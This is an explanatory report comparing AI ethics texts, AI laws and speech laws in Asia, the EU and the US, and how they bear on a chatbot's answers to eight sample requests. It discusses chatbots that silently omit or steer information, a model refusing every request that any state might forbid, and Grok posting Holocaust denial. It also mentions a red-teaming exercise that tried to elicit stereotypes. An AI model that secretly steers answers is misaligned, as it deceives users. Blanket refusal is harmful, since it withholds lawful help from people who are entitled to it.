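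An explanatory note tells developers not to distort information or options to steer people towards a particular judgement. A chatbot that silently left out the case for care homes because its developer thought Koreans ought to look after their parents would go against this advice. Soft censorship of the government's record would also go against it.

The principles may change little. In The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026), Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, pointed out that nobody faces sanctions for ignoring them. An industry official told the newspaper that companies have to do most of what they set out anyway. Culture is more prominent in South Korea's economic policy. The national plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists becoming an AI-based "cultural power" among its twelve strategic fields,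 alongside defence and computing infrastructure.

South Korea restricts some political speech. Its National Security Act punishes praise for North Korea with up to seven years in prison if the speaker knows that the praise endangers the state or its democratic order. A developer worried about how its system answers questions about North Korea would have to consult that law, because the country's AI texts do not address the subject.

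### ASEAN, Singapore and Malaysia: voluntary guides beside strict speech laws

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is soft law that advises companies on designing and using AI. Its seven principles include fairness, human-centricity and accountability. Culture matters mainly in risk assessment, where a company operating in several countries should consider how their social norms differ. The guide lists no forbidden subjects and, like the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration, leaves open whether local norms or human rights should prevail. A 2025 supplement covers generative AI, including deepfakes, inaccurate answers and inherited bias.

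Much of the ASEAN guide's structure comes from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary text the government published in 2019 and revised in 2020. Under the framework, companies should make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and keep AI human-centric. Its example of differing norms is gaming advertisements, which may be acceptable in one country but not in another. Companies can decide for themselves whether to apply the same reasoning to, say, a comic sketch about a prophet.

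Singapore protects harmony through binding laws that apply to speech in general. Racial and religious harmony is one of the five Shared Values the government set out in 1991. Under the Maintenance of Religious Harmony Act, a minister can order a person to stop spreading material that sets religious groups against one another, and parliament passed a similar law on race in 2025. If a user asked a chatbot for a sermon portraying another faith's followers as enemies, this would be a risk for the company to manage under the voluntary framework, but the user could face an order or prosecution for publishing the sermon.

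Singapore has also tested models for unfair treatment of different communities. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator organised an exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to make chatbots produce cultural stereotypes, in English and in regional languages. An answer that described one ethnic group as naturally lazy, for example, would count as a failure. A model could pass this equality test and still criticise a group's beliefs.

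Malaysia's National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, from September 2024, are voluntary too. Their seven principles include fairness, inclusiveness, and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. The guidelines contain separate advice for users, policymakers and developers, but they do not list protected beliefs. Malaysian officials commonly call race, religion and royalty the "3R" subjects, and speech about them carries particular legal risk. A developer who read only the AI guidelines would miss these restrictions, which are the ones most likely to affect a chatbot.

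### Indonesia and Vietnam: national principles with legal backing

Indonesia's state philosophy, Pancasila, consists of five principles: belief in one God, just and civilised humanity, national unity, democracy guided by deliberation, and social justice. The 2020 national AI strategy makes Pancasila the basis for AI ethics. A non-binding 2023 circular from the communications ministry sets out nine ethical values for companies and public bodies. Under "humanity", it asks them to protect human rights, social relations, and people's beliefs and opinions, but does not rank these aims.

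The principles of Pancasila can support different demands. Social justice is a good reason to build a chatbot that works in Javanese and Sundanese as well as Indonesian. National unity could justify refusing to write a leaflet for Papuan independence. Belief in one God could justify refusing to help a student with an essay arguing that no god exists, but the circular also tells developers to protect people's opinions.

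Criminal law backs some of these demands. Under Indonesia's new Criminal Code, in force since January 2026, publicly spreading communism or other ideas that conflict with Pancasila can lead to up to four years in prison. Academic study is exempt. A chatbot could therefore explain Marx to a student with little risk, but a user who published the chatbot's call for a communist movement could go to prison. Indonesia also requires online services to remove prohibited content, including material that disturbs public order. The government can block services that do not comply, and in January 2026 it temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok under its general internet rules.

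Vietnam's National Assembly passed a binding AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. One principle puts people at the centre of AI and protects human rights and privacy, but also lists national interests and national security. Another requires AI to be fair and non-discriminatory and to conform to Vietnamese ethical and cultural values. The law bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order. It does not define Vietnamese cultural values, and unlike the Chinese rules, it has no national standard that tests for them using question banks and pass marks.

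A Vietnamese court would probably find it easier to apply older laws. Article 117 of the Criminal Code punishes making or spreading material against the state, usually with five to twelve years in prison. A user who asked a chatbot for a leaflet attacking the Communist Party and then distributed it could be prosecuted under it, however "cultural values" is interpreted. Vietnam is a party to the ICCPR, so a penalty for merely criticizing the government would fail the treaty's necessity test.

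| Text | Kind | Main reference to culture or community | Rule on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Social Principles (2019) | Soft law | Individuals with diverse values | None specific |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act (2025) | Statute without penalties | None | None |
| Japan, second basic plan (2026) | Government policy | AI based on Japan's culture and customs | None specific |
| South Korea, national standards (2020) | Soft law | Diversity, publicness and solidarity | None specific |
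| South Korea, AI Basic Act (2026) | Statute with fines | None in its purpose clause, which names dignity and rights | Labels on AI output |
| South Korea, ethics principles (2026) | Soft law | A common good that society defines in debate | Advice against distorting information |
| ASEAN guide (2024) | Soft law | Differences in social norms | None specific |
| Singapore, model framework (2020) | Soft law | Differences in social norms | None specific |
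| Malaysia, national guidelines (2024) | Soft law | Inclusiveness | None specific |
| Indonesia, strategy (2020) and circular (2023) | Policy and soft law | Pancasila; social relations and beliefs | None specific |
| Vietnam, AI law (2025) | Statute | Vietnamese ethical and cultural values | Ban on some dangerous fake content |

### SEA-LION and other public models

Several Asian governments also fund models built for their languages and societies. The best-known regional example is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops it with public money and lets anyone download the weights.

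AI Singapore trained the first version from scratch and released it in 2023. About 13 per cent of its training text was in Southeast Asian languages, compared with about 0.5 per cent for Meta's Llama 2. The project covers eleven languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Tamil, Burmese and Khmer. Its developers wanted to correct a shortage of data. A model trained on little Khmer text will write the language badly and contain little information about Cambodian life, even if its developer does not intend to favour another culture.

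Later versions start from existing models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore trains these models further on regional text and then on instructions and answers in local languages. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. But as with Russia's "national" models, the result can keep refusals and other behaviours that the original developer trained into it, unless the extra training changes them.

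AI Singapore's test suite, SEA-HELM, has five parts: standard language tasks, chatbot skills such as following instructions, knowledge of grammar and usage, culture, and safety. Native speakers helped to write and check the material. The Filipino culture test, Kalahi, has 150 handwritten questions about everyday situations in the Philippines. When Kalahi came out in 2024, the best model answered 46 per cent correctly, compared with 89 per cent for native speakers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are mainly useful as an example of the kind of gap the test was designed to detect.

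These tests measure cultural fit largely by language and knowledge. A model with a high score should recognise a Filipino custom and give advice that makes sense to someone who follows it. The score does not show whether the model would refuse to criticise a president or a king. The same model could give a Thai user a fluent, well-informed answer about the monarchy that breaks Thai law.

The boundary between knowledge and values is less clear when a test includes reference answers. LLM-jp, a Japanese project led by the publicly funded National Institute of Informatics, created the safety dataset AnswerCarefully. It contains 1,800 difficult questions with reference answers, which people wrote to reflect how Japanese users live and what they might ask. Anyone who writes a reference answer about discrimination or suicide has to decide what a good response is, and training on those answers teaches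 the model that judgment. Even so, the dataset is meant to prevent harm to users and others rather than to promote a national ideology.

### How background law changes the same words

Japan's Social Principles and Malaysia's national guidelines both say that AI should serve human well-being and should not discriminate unfairly, and both are voluntary. Yet a developer who follows them faces different legal risks in each country, because their laws on monarchy and equality differ.

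A user might ask a chatbot for a leaflet ridiculing the monarch. Under Malaysia's Sedition Act of 1948, words that tend to bring a ruler into hatred or contempt can carry up to three years in prison for a first offence. A developer there has a strong reason to make the chatbot refuse, even though the country's AI guidelines do not mention the king. Japan abolished its special crime of insulting the emperor in 1947. Ordinary defamation law still protects him, but a leaflet that mocks the institution or argues for a republic is lawful. Japan is also bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Malaysia has not joined.

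Suppose a public university uses AI to select scholarship students and reserves some places for one ethnic group. Article 14 of Japan's constitution forbids discrimination by race, creed, sex, social status or family origin, so such a quota would be hard to defend there. Article 8 of Malaysia's constitution also guarantees equality, but it allows exceptions that the constitution authorises. Article 153 contains one of these, permitting reserved places for Malays and the indigenous peoples of Sabah and Sarawak. An auditor who applied the same fairness test in both countries could therefore fault the Malaysian system for a result that the constitution permits.

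## Europe and the United States: rights and neutrality as national values

European and US texts on AI seldom mention national culture. The European Union counts human rights among its founding values and has based a binding AI law on them. The US government wants the language models it buys to be truthful and politically neutral, and in July 2026 a federal regulator proposed a similar standard for private chatbots. Officials in both places present these demands as what anyone would want from AI. But European states also restrict speech for historical and religious reasons, and the US idea of neutrality comes from a domestic dispute about race and gender.

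### Rights as the content of Union values

Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union is about as general as the Chinese Communist Party's list of values (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, 2008). It also describes the member states as sharing a plural, tolerant and just society with solidarity, equality between women and men, and no discrimination (ERA, *Selection of Treaties and Protocols provisions*). In the EU, though, independent courts interpret such words, and they have a detailed text to work from.

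That text is the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal force as the treaties since 2009. Its rights range from free expression to the right of elderly people to a life of dignity and independence. The latter gives a chatbot a reason to ask what an ageing father wants before it discusses his children's duties, although it does not settle whether he should move into a care home. Article 52's test for limiting Charter rights is close to the ICCPR's, but it permits broader aims, including any general interest that the Union recognises.

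The Charter also requires the Union to respect cultural, religious and linguistic diversity. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it affects developers mainly through other legislation.

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which are soft law. The group derived four principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand how a system reaches its results. It expected these principles to conflict and asked developers to document how they resolved each conflict. But it held that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that developers may not trade them away, a limit that SDAIA's Humanity principle does not include.

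The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each state choose how to address risks from other private companies. The EU, the United States, Japan and Canada have all signed it, which supports the idea that the treaty's values are not only European.

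### Which AI Act duties apply in December 2026

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, including foreign ones that offer AI in the Union. Recital 1 calls for AI "in accordance with Union values" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 1*). Recital 6 defines those values by citing Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union and links them to the Charter (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 6*). Recital 7 adds that rules for high-risk systems should take account of the 2019 guidelines (Mishcon de Reya, *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*). These recitals are the Act's nearest equivalent to a cultural-values clause. They help courts interpret the Act, but a regulator cannot fine a company for breaching one.

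Article 1 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 1*, is part of the Act's binding text. It combines the commercial purpose of improving the internal market for AI with a high level of protection for health, safety and Charter rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The drafters thus treated political values as part of those rights. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, argues that rights in the Act are more than aspirations because they serve as legal thresholds and trigger procedures.

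Many of those procedures have not started because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Duty | Start date | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
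| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education | 2 December 2027 | No |
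| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The delay affects the clearest example of a breach of Union values, a recruitment tool that ranks women below equally qualified men. Its provider does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk rules. An employer who uses the tool can still lose a discrimination case, because EU equality law has applied to hiring for decades.

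For a chatbot, the duties on general-purpose models matter more. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can demand access to a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

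These duties don't require a model to express European opinions. A provider could offer a chatbot that produces arguments for abolishing the EU, or for monarchy over democracy, without breaching them, but it might breach them by using the chatbot to manipulate millions of voters. The Act mostly regulates how providers manage risks and what they disclose, and leaves the content of individual answers to other laws.

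### Speech limits that come from European history

Those other laws make it harder to call the European approach universal. The rights themselves have wide support, since most of the world's states have joined the ICCPR. But European states disagree with the UN Human Rights Committee, and with one another, about the limits of those rights.

| Speech | A stricter state | A more permissive state |
|---|---|---|
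| Denying the Holocaust | Germany: up to five years in prison if the denial could disturb public peace | United Kingdom: no specific offence |
| Mocking a religion | Poland: up to two years in prison for offending religious feelings | France: no offence of blasphemy |
| Insulting the king | Spain: up to two years in prison for serious insults | Belgium: its Constitutional Court ruled against the ban in 2021 |

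A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish genocide denial where it is likely to incite violence or hatred, but lets them add further conditions. In 2007, Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a ban on mere denial. France bans denial of the Nazi crimes against humanity without requiring proof of incitement. The French ban is hard to reconcile with the UN Human Rights Committee's position against general bans on mistaken opinions about the past.

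The European Court of Human Rights has openly relied on history to justify laws against Holocaust denial. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), it ruled for a Turkish politician whom Switzerland had convicted of denying the Armenian genocide. The Court distinguished Holocaust denial partly because of the experience of the states that ban it, where denial implies antisemitism and hostility to democracy. This is a serious argument for a German ban, but it appeals to national history, as Chinese and Russian officials do to justify protecting their own accounts of the past. Although the German law protects a well-documented fact and the descendants of victims, and the Chinese ban on "historical nihilism" protects a ruling party, both make the limits of speech depend on a country's history.

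Religion receives some protection too. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the same court upheld a €480 fine on a woman who had suggested at a seminar that Muhammad was a paedophile. It allowed Austria a wide margin of appreciation in keeping religious peace. A comic sketch about a prophet would be legal in most of Europe, but after this judgment a developer could not promise that every such sketch would be legal.

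Most of these offences require someone to spread the words publicly, so a chatbot's private answer to one user may not count, but its posts on a social network are more likely to. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors added Holocaust denial to an investigation of X after its chatbot, Grok, posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. The European Commission opened its own investigation in January 2026, but over sexually explicit images, under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Digital Services Act treats content as illegal if it breaches EU law or any member state's law that complies with EU law. A single European setting for a chatbot would therefore be too strict in some countries or too lax in others.

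Member states also disagree about the values themselves. A 2021 Hungarian law restricts minors' access to depictions of homosexuality, and the government defended it as protecting children and the rights of parents. The Commission sued, arguing that the law breached Article 2 directly. Both sides claimed to be defending European values, so a developer told only to follow "European" values would not know whose reading to use.

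### A Swiss charter for a Swiss model

Some European model projects openly appeal to national culture. One of the best documented is Apertus, funded by Switzerland, which belongs to the Council of Europe but not the EU. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released its weights in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which has fewer than 100,000 speakers.

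Up to this point Apertus resembles SEA-LION, whose developers also wanted to correct a shortage of data. But the Swiss team also wrote a "Swiss AI Charter", which draws on the country's constitutional and civic traditions, such as consensus-building, and used it during post-training to judge competing answers to contested questions. The charter therefore sets a local default on moral and political matters, the second of the five things a cultural-values clause can require. It is voluntary and restricts nobody's speech. Because anyone can download the weights, a user in Lagos who runs Apertus also gets a model trained to favor answers that fit Swiss civic traditions.

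### The US order on "woke AI" and the rules for buying models

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, binds federal agencies. It describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a US term for programmes meant to help under-represented groups, as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers.

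Trump's order set two conditions for models that agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats them and tells agencies how to carry out the order. The memo is by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

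The last condition allows a model to write a socialist speech for someone who asks for one, and it allows a developer to build in an opinion if users can easily find out about it. The main target is undisclosed preferences, so the wording would also count against a model whose developer had secretly trained it to favour the core socialist values.

Vought's memo binds agencies, which apply it to vendors through contracts. New contracts for language models must contain the principles, and agencies should amend existing ones where practicable. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. The memo excludes national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office extends it. Agencies have begun to apply the memo. For example, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026)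 instructs its contracting staff to put the two principles into new solicitations and orders.

In practice the memo mostly requires paperwork. A vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo does not prohibit any particular model. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts, bias test results and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. A company that retrained its model to satisfy Saudi or European regulators might therefore have to tell a US agency what it changed.

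### The FTC's theory of deception

In the 2025 order, Trump said the government should be wary of regulating how private companies' models work, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported. That December he signed another order telling the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to address state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI output. The FTC responded with its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and both of its commissioners voted on 1 July 2026 to publish it for comment.

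Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a binding law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Companies advertise AI as a tool for solving problems, so consumers reasonably expect the best answer the technology can give. The FTC mentions one developer's finding that, more than 90 per cent of the time, people accept answers without checking them. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal is therefore likely to be deceiving its customers, whatever its motive. Honest errors do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its other goals clearly and persistently, but boilerplate disclaimers are unlikely to be enough.

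According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC's examples include building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The second example is soft censorship, and it would cover a chatbot that left out criticism of a king without saying so. That behaviour is closer to what the Oversight Board studied than to the dispute over DEI.

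Obeying a state's law would be no defence. The FTC's main target is Colorado, which in May 2026 replaced its law on AI discrimination with a lighter one based on disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The FTC suggests that federal law may override even the lighter version. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made a similar argument about foreign laws in August 2025, warning US technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy the EU or other governments could breach Section 5.

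The statement is still a proposal. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the official notice has no effective date. Even a final version would only announce how the FTC reads Section 5. To enforce that reading, the agency would have to bring a case against a company and persuade a court. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the real one concerns ordinary misleading advertising.

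### Whether neutrality is a national value

The government's case is strongest on procurement. A buyer may choose what it buys, and a civil servant who asks a factual question has good reason to want an answer without hidden politics. The neutrality principle is also worded to cover any ideology, so it should apply equally to a model that secretly favours conservatives. For private chatbots, the FTC bases its standard on what consumers expect rather than on a list of approved opinions. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the US think tank TechFreedom, agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and cited recent cases over false claims about AI performance. Trump also claimed that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI "and neither do other countries".

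Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, reply that there is no neutral model to return to. Before post-training, a model is barely usable, and post-training consists of choices about which answers are better. They quote Rozado and Tetlock, who study political bias in AI, to argue that even a representative group of human raters would reproduce its own society's norms. On this view, a model that most Americans found neutral would have American assumptions.

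The three groups also argue that the government has taken a side. The 2025 order lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as objectionable, and the FTC's proposal singles out "equity" and attempts to correct "historical injustices". The groups accept that the order may be lawful for the government's own purchases, but say that applying the same preferences to private companies would violate the First Amendment to the US constitution, which protects free speech. They compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to drop their editorial goals or print a disclaimer, and warn that a later FTC could use the same power over answers about vaccines or climate science. The Brennan Center (2025), a US law and policy institute, had already predicted that the procurement order would promote censorship.

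Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could breach Section 5 under the proposal. Part of the dispute is factual, as NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. If managers used to underrate women, the recruitment tool trained on their decisions will underrate women too, and correcting it brings its predictions closer to how well applicants would do the job. If the training data were sound, an adjustment made only to equalise results could reduce accuracy. The FTC's theory is reasonable only in that case, and only if the company hides the adjustment.

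The critics are right that the neutrality the US requires is partly a national value. A rule against hidden steering would make sense in any country, and disclosure is a fair way to enforce it. But the list of suspect ideas comes from US politics, and some of them are close to official policy elsewhere. Equality between women and men is one of the EU's founding values, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights permits measures that favour the under-represented sex. A developer that built that commitment into a model could be following EU values and still be encoding an ideological judgment under the US rule.

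### What a developer could check from the texts alone

Neither system has anything like the question banks and pass marks in China's national standard. A developer can verify that it has done the required paperwork, but it has to guess whether its model conforms to the values.

| Text | Whom it binds | What a developer can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, transparency rules | Providers and users of chatbots and content generators | Whether the chatbot identifies itself as AI and deepfakes have labels | Some borderline cases |
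| AI Act, duties on the most advanced models | Their providers | Whether it has notified the Commission and assessed the risks | How much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable |
| US procurement memo | Federal agencies, and vendors by contract | Whether it has supplied the documents | Whether answers are truthful and neutral |
| FTC proposal | Nobody yet | Whether it has published a disclosure | What consumers expect, and how prominent a disclosure must be |

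In the EU, officials and companies are working out the missing detail together. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice on the AI Act's duties, and the AI Office has held technical meetings with them about assessing large-scale risks. A large US company can learn in these meetings what the AI Office considers adequate, which gives it an advantage over a small developer who has only the text.

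The US memo mentions one usable method, testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics. Suppose a developer asks a model for 100 speeches supporting stricter immigration rules and 100 opposing them, and the model refuses nine of the first group and three of the second. The memo does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. The gap would also not prove a breach, because the principle forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally, and a gap of this size could come from the training data by accident.

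## What each text would require of one model: the same eight requests compared

A developer who can't tell from a country's AI texts whether its model conforms can still check, for a fixed set of requests, whether each text determines how the model should answer. The eight requests below cover religion, sexuality, politics, history and one everyday matter. Suppose someone in each place types them into a consumer chatbot. The user is an adult except in the second request, and the head of state is that of the user's own country.

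In the table, a text settles a request if it forbids some answer or requires one. If neither the AI text nor other law does so, the developer may choose how the model answers. The AI texts differ in legal force. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have soft law. China has the binding Interim Measures and a voluntary national standard, the EU has the binding AI Act, and Japan has voluntary principles and a statute without penalties. The United States has a memo that binds federal agencies and an FTC proposal that is not yet binding.

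Nearly every cell is an inference, marked "inf.", because hardly any of these texts mention the request by name.

| Request | Saudi Arabia | UAE | China | Japan | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best arguments for atheism | Other law forbids (inf.) | Other law may forbid (inf.) | AI text requires an answer (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | Neither (inf.) |
| Advice to a gay teenager | Other law forbids supportive advice (inf.) | Other law forbids supportive advice (inf.) | AI text requires an answer (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | Other law in many member states forbids worse treatment (inf.) | Other law in some states forbids worse treatment (inf.) |
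| Flyer criticising the head of state | Other law forbids (inf.) | Other law forbids (inf.) | AI text forbids (inf.) | Neither | Neither, though some member states punish serious insults (inf.) | Neither |
| What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 | Neither (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | AI text forbids a full account (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | Neither (inf.) |
| Whether Taiwan is a country | Neither (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | AI text forbids "yes" (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | Neither (inf.) |
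| Cartoon of the Prophet Muhammad | Other law forbids (inf.) | Other law forbids (inf.) | AI text may forbid (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | Other law may forbid in a few member states (inf.) | Neither (inf.) |
| Essay denying the Holocaust | Neither (inf.) | Other law may forbid (inf.) | AI text forbids (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | Other law forbids in many member states (inf.) | Neither (inf.) |
| Cocktail recipe | Other law may forbid (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | AI text requires an answer (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | Neither (inf.) | Neither (inf.) |

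The two unmarked cells rest on the Oversight Board's research into political criticism. The Board's *An Export We Don't Want* reports that five of the countries studied either had no laws criminalising criticism of the authorities or did not enforce them. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) notes that Japan and the United States were among the five.

China's AI text is the only one that settles any of the eight requests. The Saudi principles and the UAE Charter both contain a cultural-values clause, but neither settles any of the requests. The UAE government's *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) refers developers to "international treaties and local laws", and those local laws settle the requests instead.

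### The hardest cells

The Saudi rule on atheism depends on a regulation that may have lapsed. In 2014 Saudi Arabia classed "calling for atheist thought in any form" as terrorism, according to the American Humanist Association's *Saudi Arabia’s New Law Defines Atheism as Terrorism* (2014). A new counter-terrorism law replaced the 2014 law in 2017, and it is unclear whether the ban on atheist thought survived. Even if it did, a philosophy student who wants to understand the problem of evil is not calling for atheist thought.

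The Anti-Cyber Crime Law is a safer basis for the cell. In the translation hosted by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), Article 6 covers preparing or storing material that impinges on religious values, so an essay could break the law before anyone publishes it. However, a refusal is hard to reconcile with the Saudi fairness principle, as Baker McKenzie summarises it, because a chatbot that argues for Islam but not for atheism treats believers better than non-believers. That principle is not legally binding, though, while Article 6 carries a prison sentence.

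Whether advice to the gay teenager is lawful depends largely on its content. If a 15-year-old boy in Jeddah asks how to tell his parents he is gay, a chatbot could probably explain the legal danger, urge him to think about his safety and suggest finding an adult he trusts without breaking the law. But an answer that called same-sex relationships normal and healthy could count as an offence against public morals in Saudi Arabia, where courts can punish sex between men.

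In Europe, by contrast, the legal risk lies in refusing. EU equality law covers sexual orientation only at work, but many member states extend the protection to customers. Ireland's Equal Status Acts, for example, forbid businesses to treat customers worse because of their sexual orientation. A chatbot that helps straight teenagers with their love lives but turns gay ones away would probably break that law. California has a similar law, but a US developer could cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples. A chatbot's advice may be expression in the same sense as the websites, but no court has settled the point.

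In three of the Chinese cells, the AI text requires an answer. This requirement comes from the national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), under which a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". The atheism request qualifies for an answer because atheism is the Communist Party's own position, and the cocktail request because a cocktail carries none of the standard's 31 risks. The case of the gay teenager is less certain because the standard names gender and health among the subjects a model should not refuse, but does not mention sexual orientation.

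The cartoon is the least certain of the Chinese entries in the table. The 31 risks include discrimination on the basis of belief and promoting ethnic hatred. Since several of China's ethnic minorities are mostly Muslim, an official could treat a mocking cartoon as an insult to them, but a plain drawing in an art-history lesson would probably be allowed.

Answering a plain "yes" when asked whether Taiwan is a state would almost certainly violate Article 4 of China's Interim Measures, which forbids inciting separatism and undermining national unity. The governments in the other five columns don't recognise Taiwan as a state either, but their diplomatic policies don't restrict what a chatbot can say.

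Saudi Arabia bans alcohol for nearly everyone, but Article 6 does not mention it, so a prosecutor would have to argue that a cocktail recipe harms public morals. A cautious company might block such recipes anyway, though a company that allowed them would probably never hear from the authorities.

### When one answer can satisfy every state

A model can answer a request in many ways, and refusing counts as one of them. Each state forbids some of these answers, and a few states also impose a duty that only some answers fulfil. An answer complies everywhere if no state forbids it and it fulfils every state's duty. A model that gives everyone the same answer can comply with all the states only if every request has at least one such answer.

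This is a stricter definition of conflict than the everyday one. Japan permits the cartoon and Saudi Arabia forbids it, so the two countries disagree, but a company can obey both by not drawing it. The US Supreme Court used the same definition in a 1993 antitrust case about foreign reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers. According to LexPlug's summary of *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*, a "true conflict" exists only where someone cannot comply with both countries' laws. The law of the reinsurers' home country had not required the conduct at issue. The Court was deciding when American judges should hold back out of respect for foreign law, not what a company should do, but the definition applies here too.

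### Why bans alone never make compliance impossible

Suppose that every state forbids some responses but never requires one. No state can then forbid refusing, since that would be a duty to answer. A refusal therefore lies outside every *F(s)*, and every request has at least one response that breaks no state's rules. This is true for any number of states. Even if every government in the world banned a long list of subjects, a model could comply with all of them by refusing requests on any listed subject.

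For each of the eight requests, at least one state in the table forbids, or may forbid, a full answer. A single model that refused whatever any of the six might forbid would therefore refuse all eight, mostly to users who live outside the state whose rule led to the refusal. A user in Osaka would be refused every time, although Japan forbids none of the eight. Few people will miss the essay denying the Holocaust, but the teenager may have nobody else to ask.

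The strictest state on each subject sets the rule for everyone, so the result matches no country's law. Saudi Arabia would decide what the world may read about atheism, China would decide on Taiwan, and Germany and France on the Holocaust. Calvert gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate about events in China or Saudi Arabia. Their flyers are lawful in Australia, but a chatbot might not help make them. The Oversight Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy" and warns that it can happen unintentionally, for instance through bias in the training data.

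A developer can reduce the drawbacks by looking for a fuller answer that every state accepts. If asked about Taiwan, the model could reply that Beijing considers the island part of China and that most governments do not recognise it as a state. Both statements are true, and Chinese officials would probably tolerate them. But the reply leaves out Taiwan's elected government, its army and its passports, which is most of what someone asking the question needs to know.

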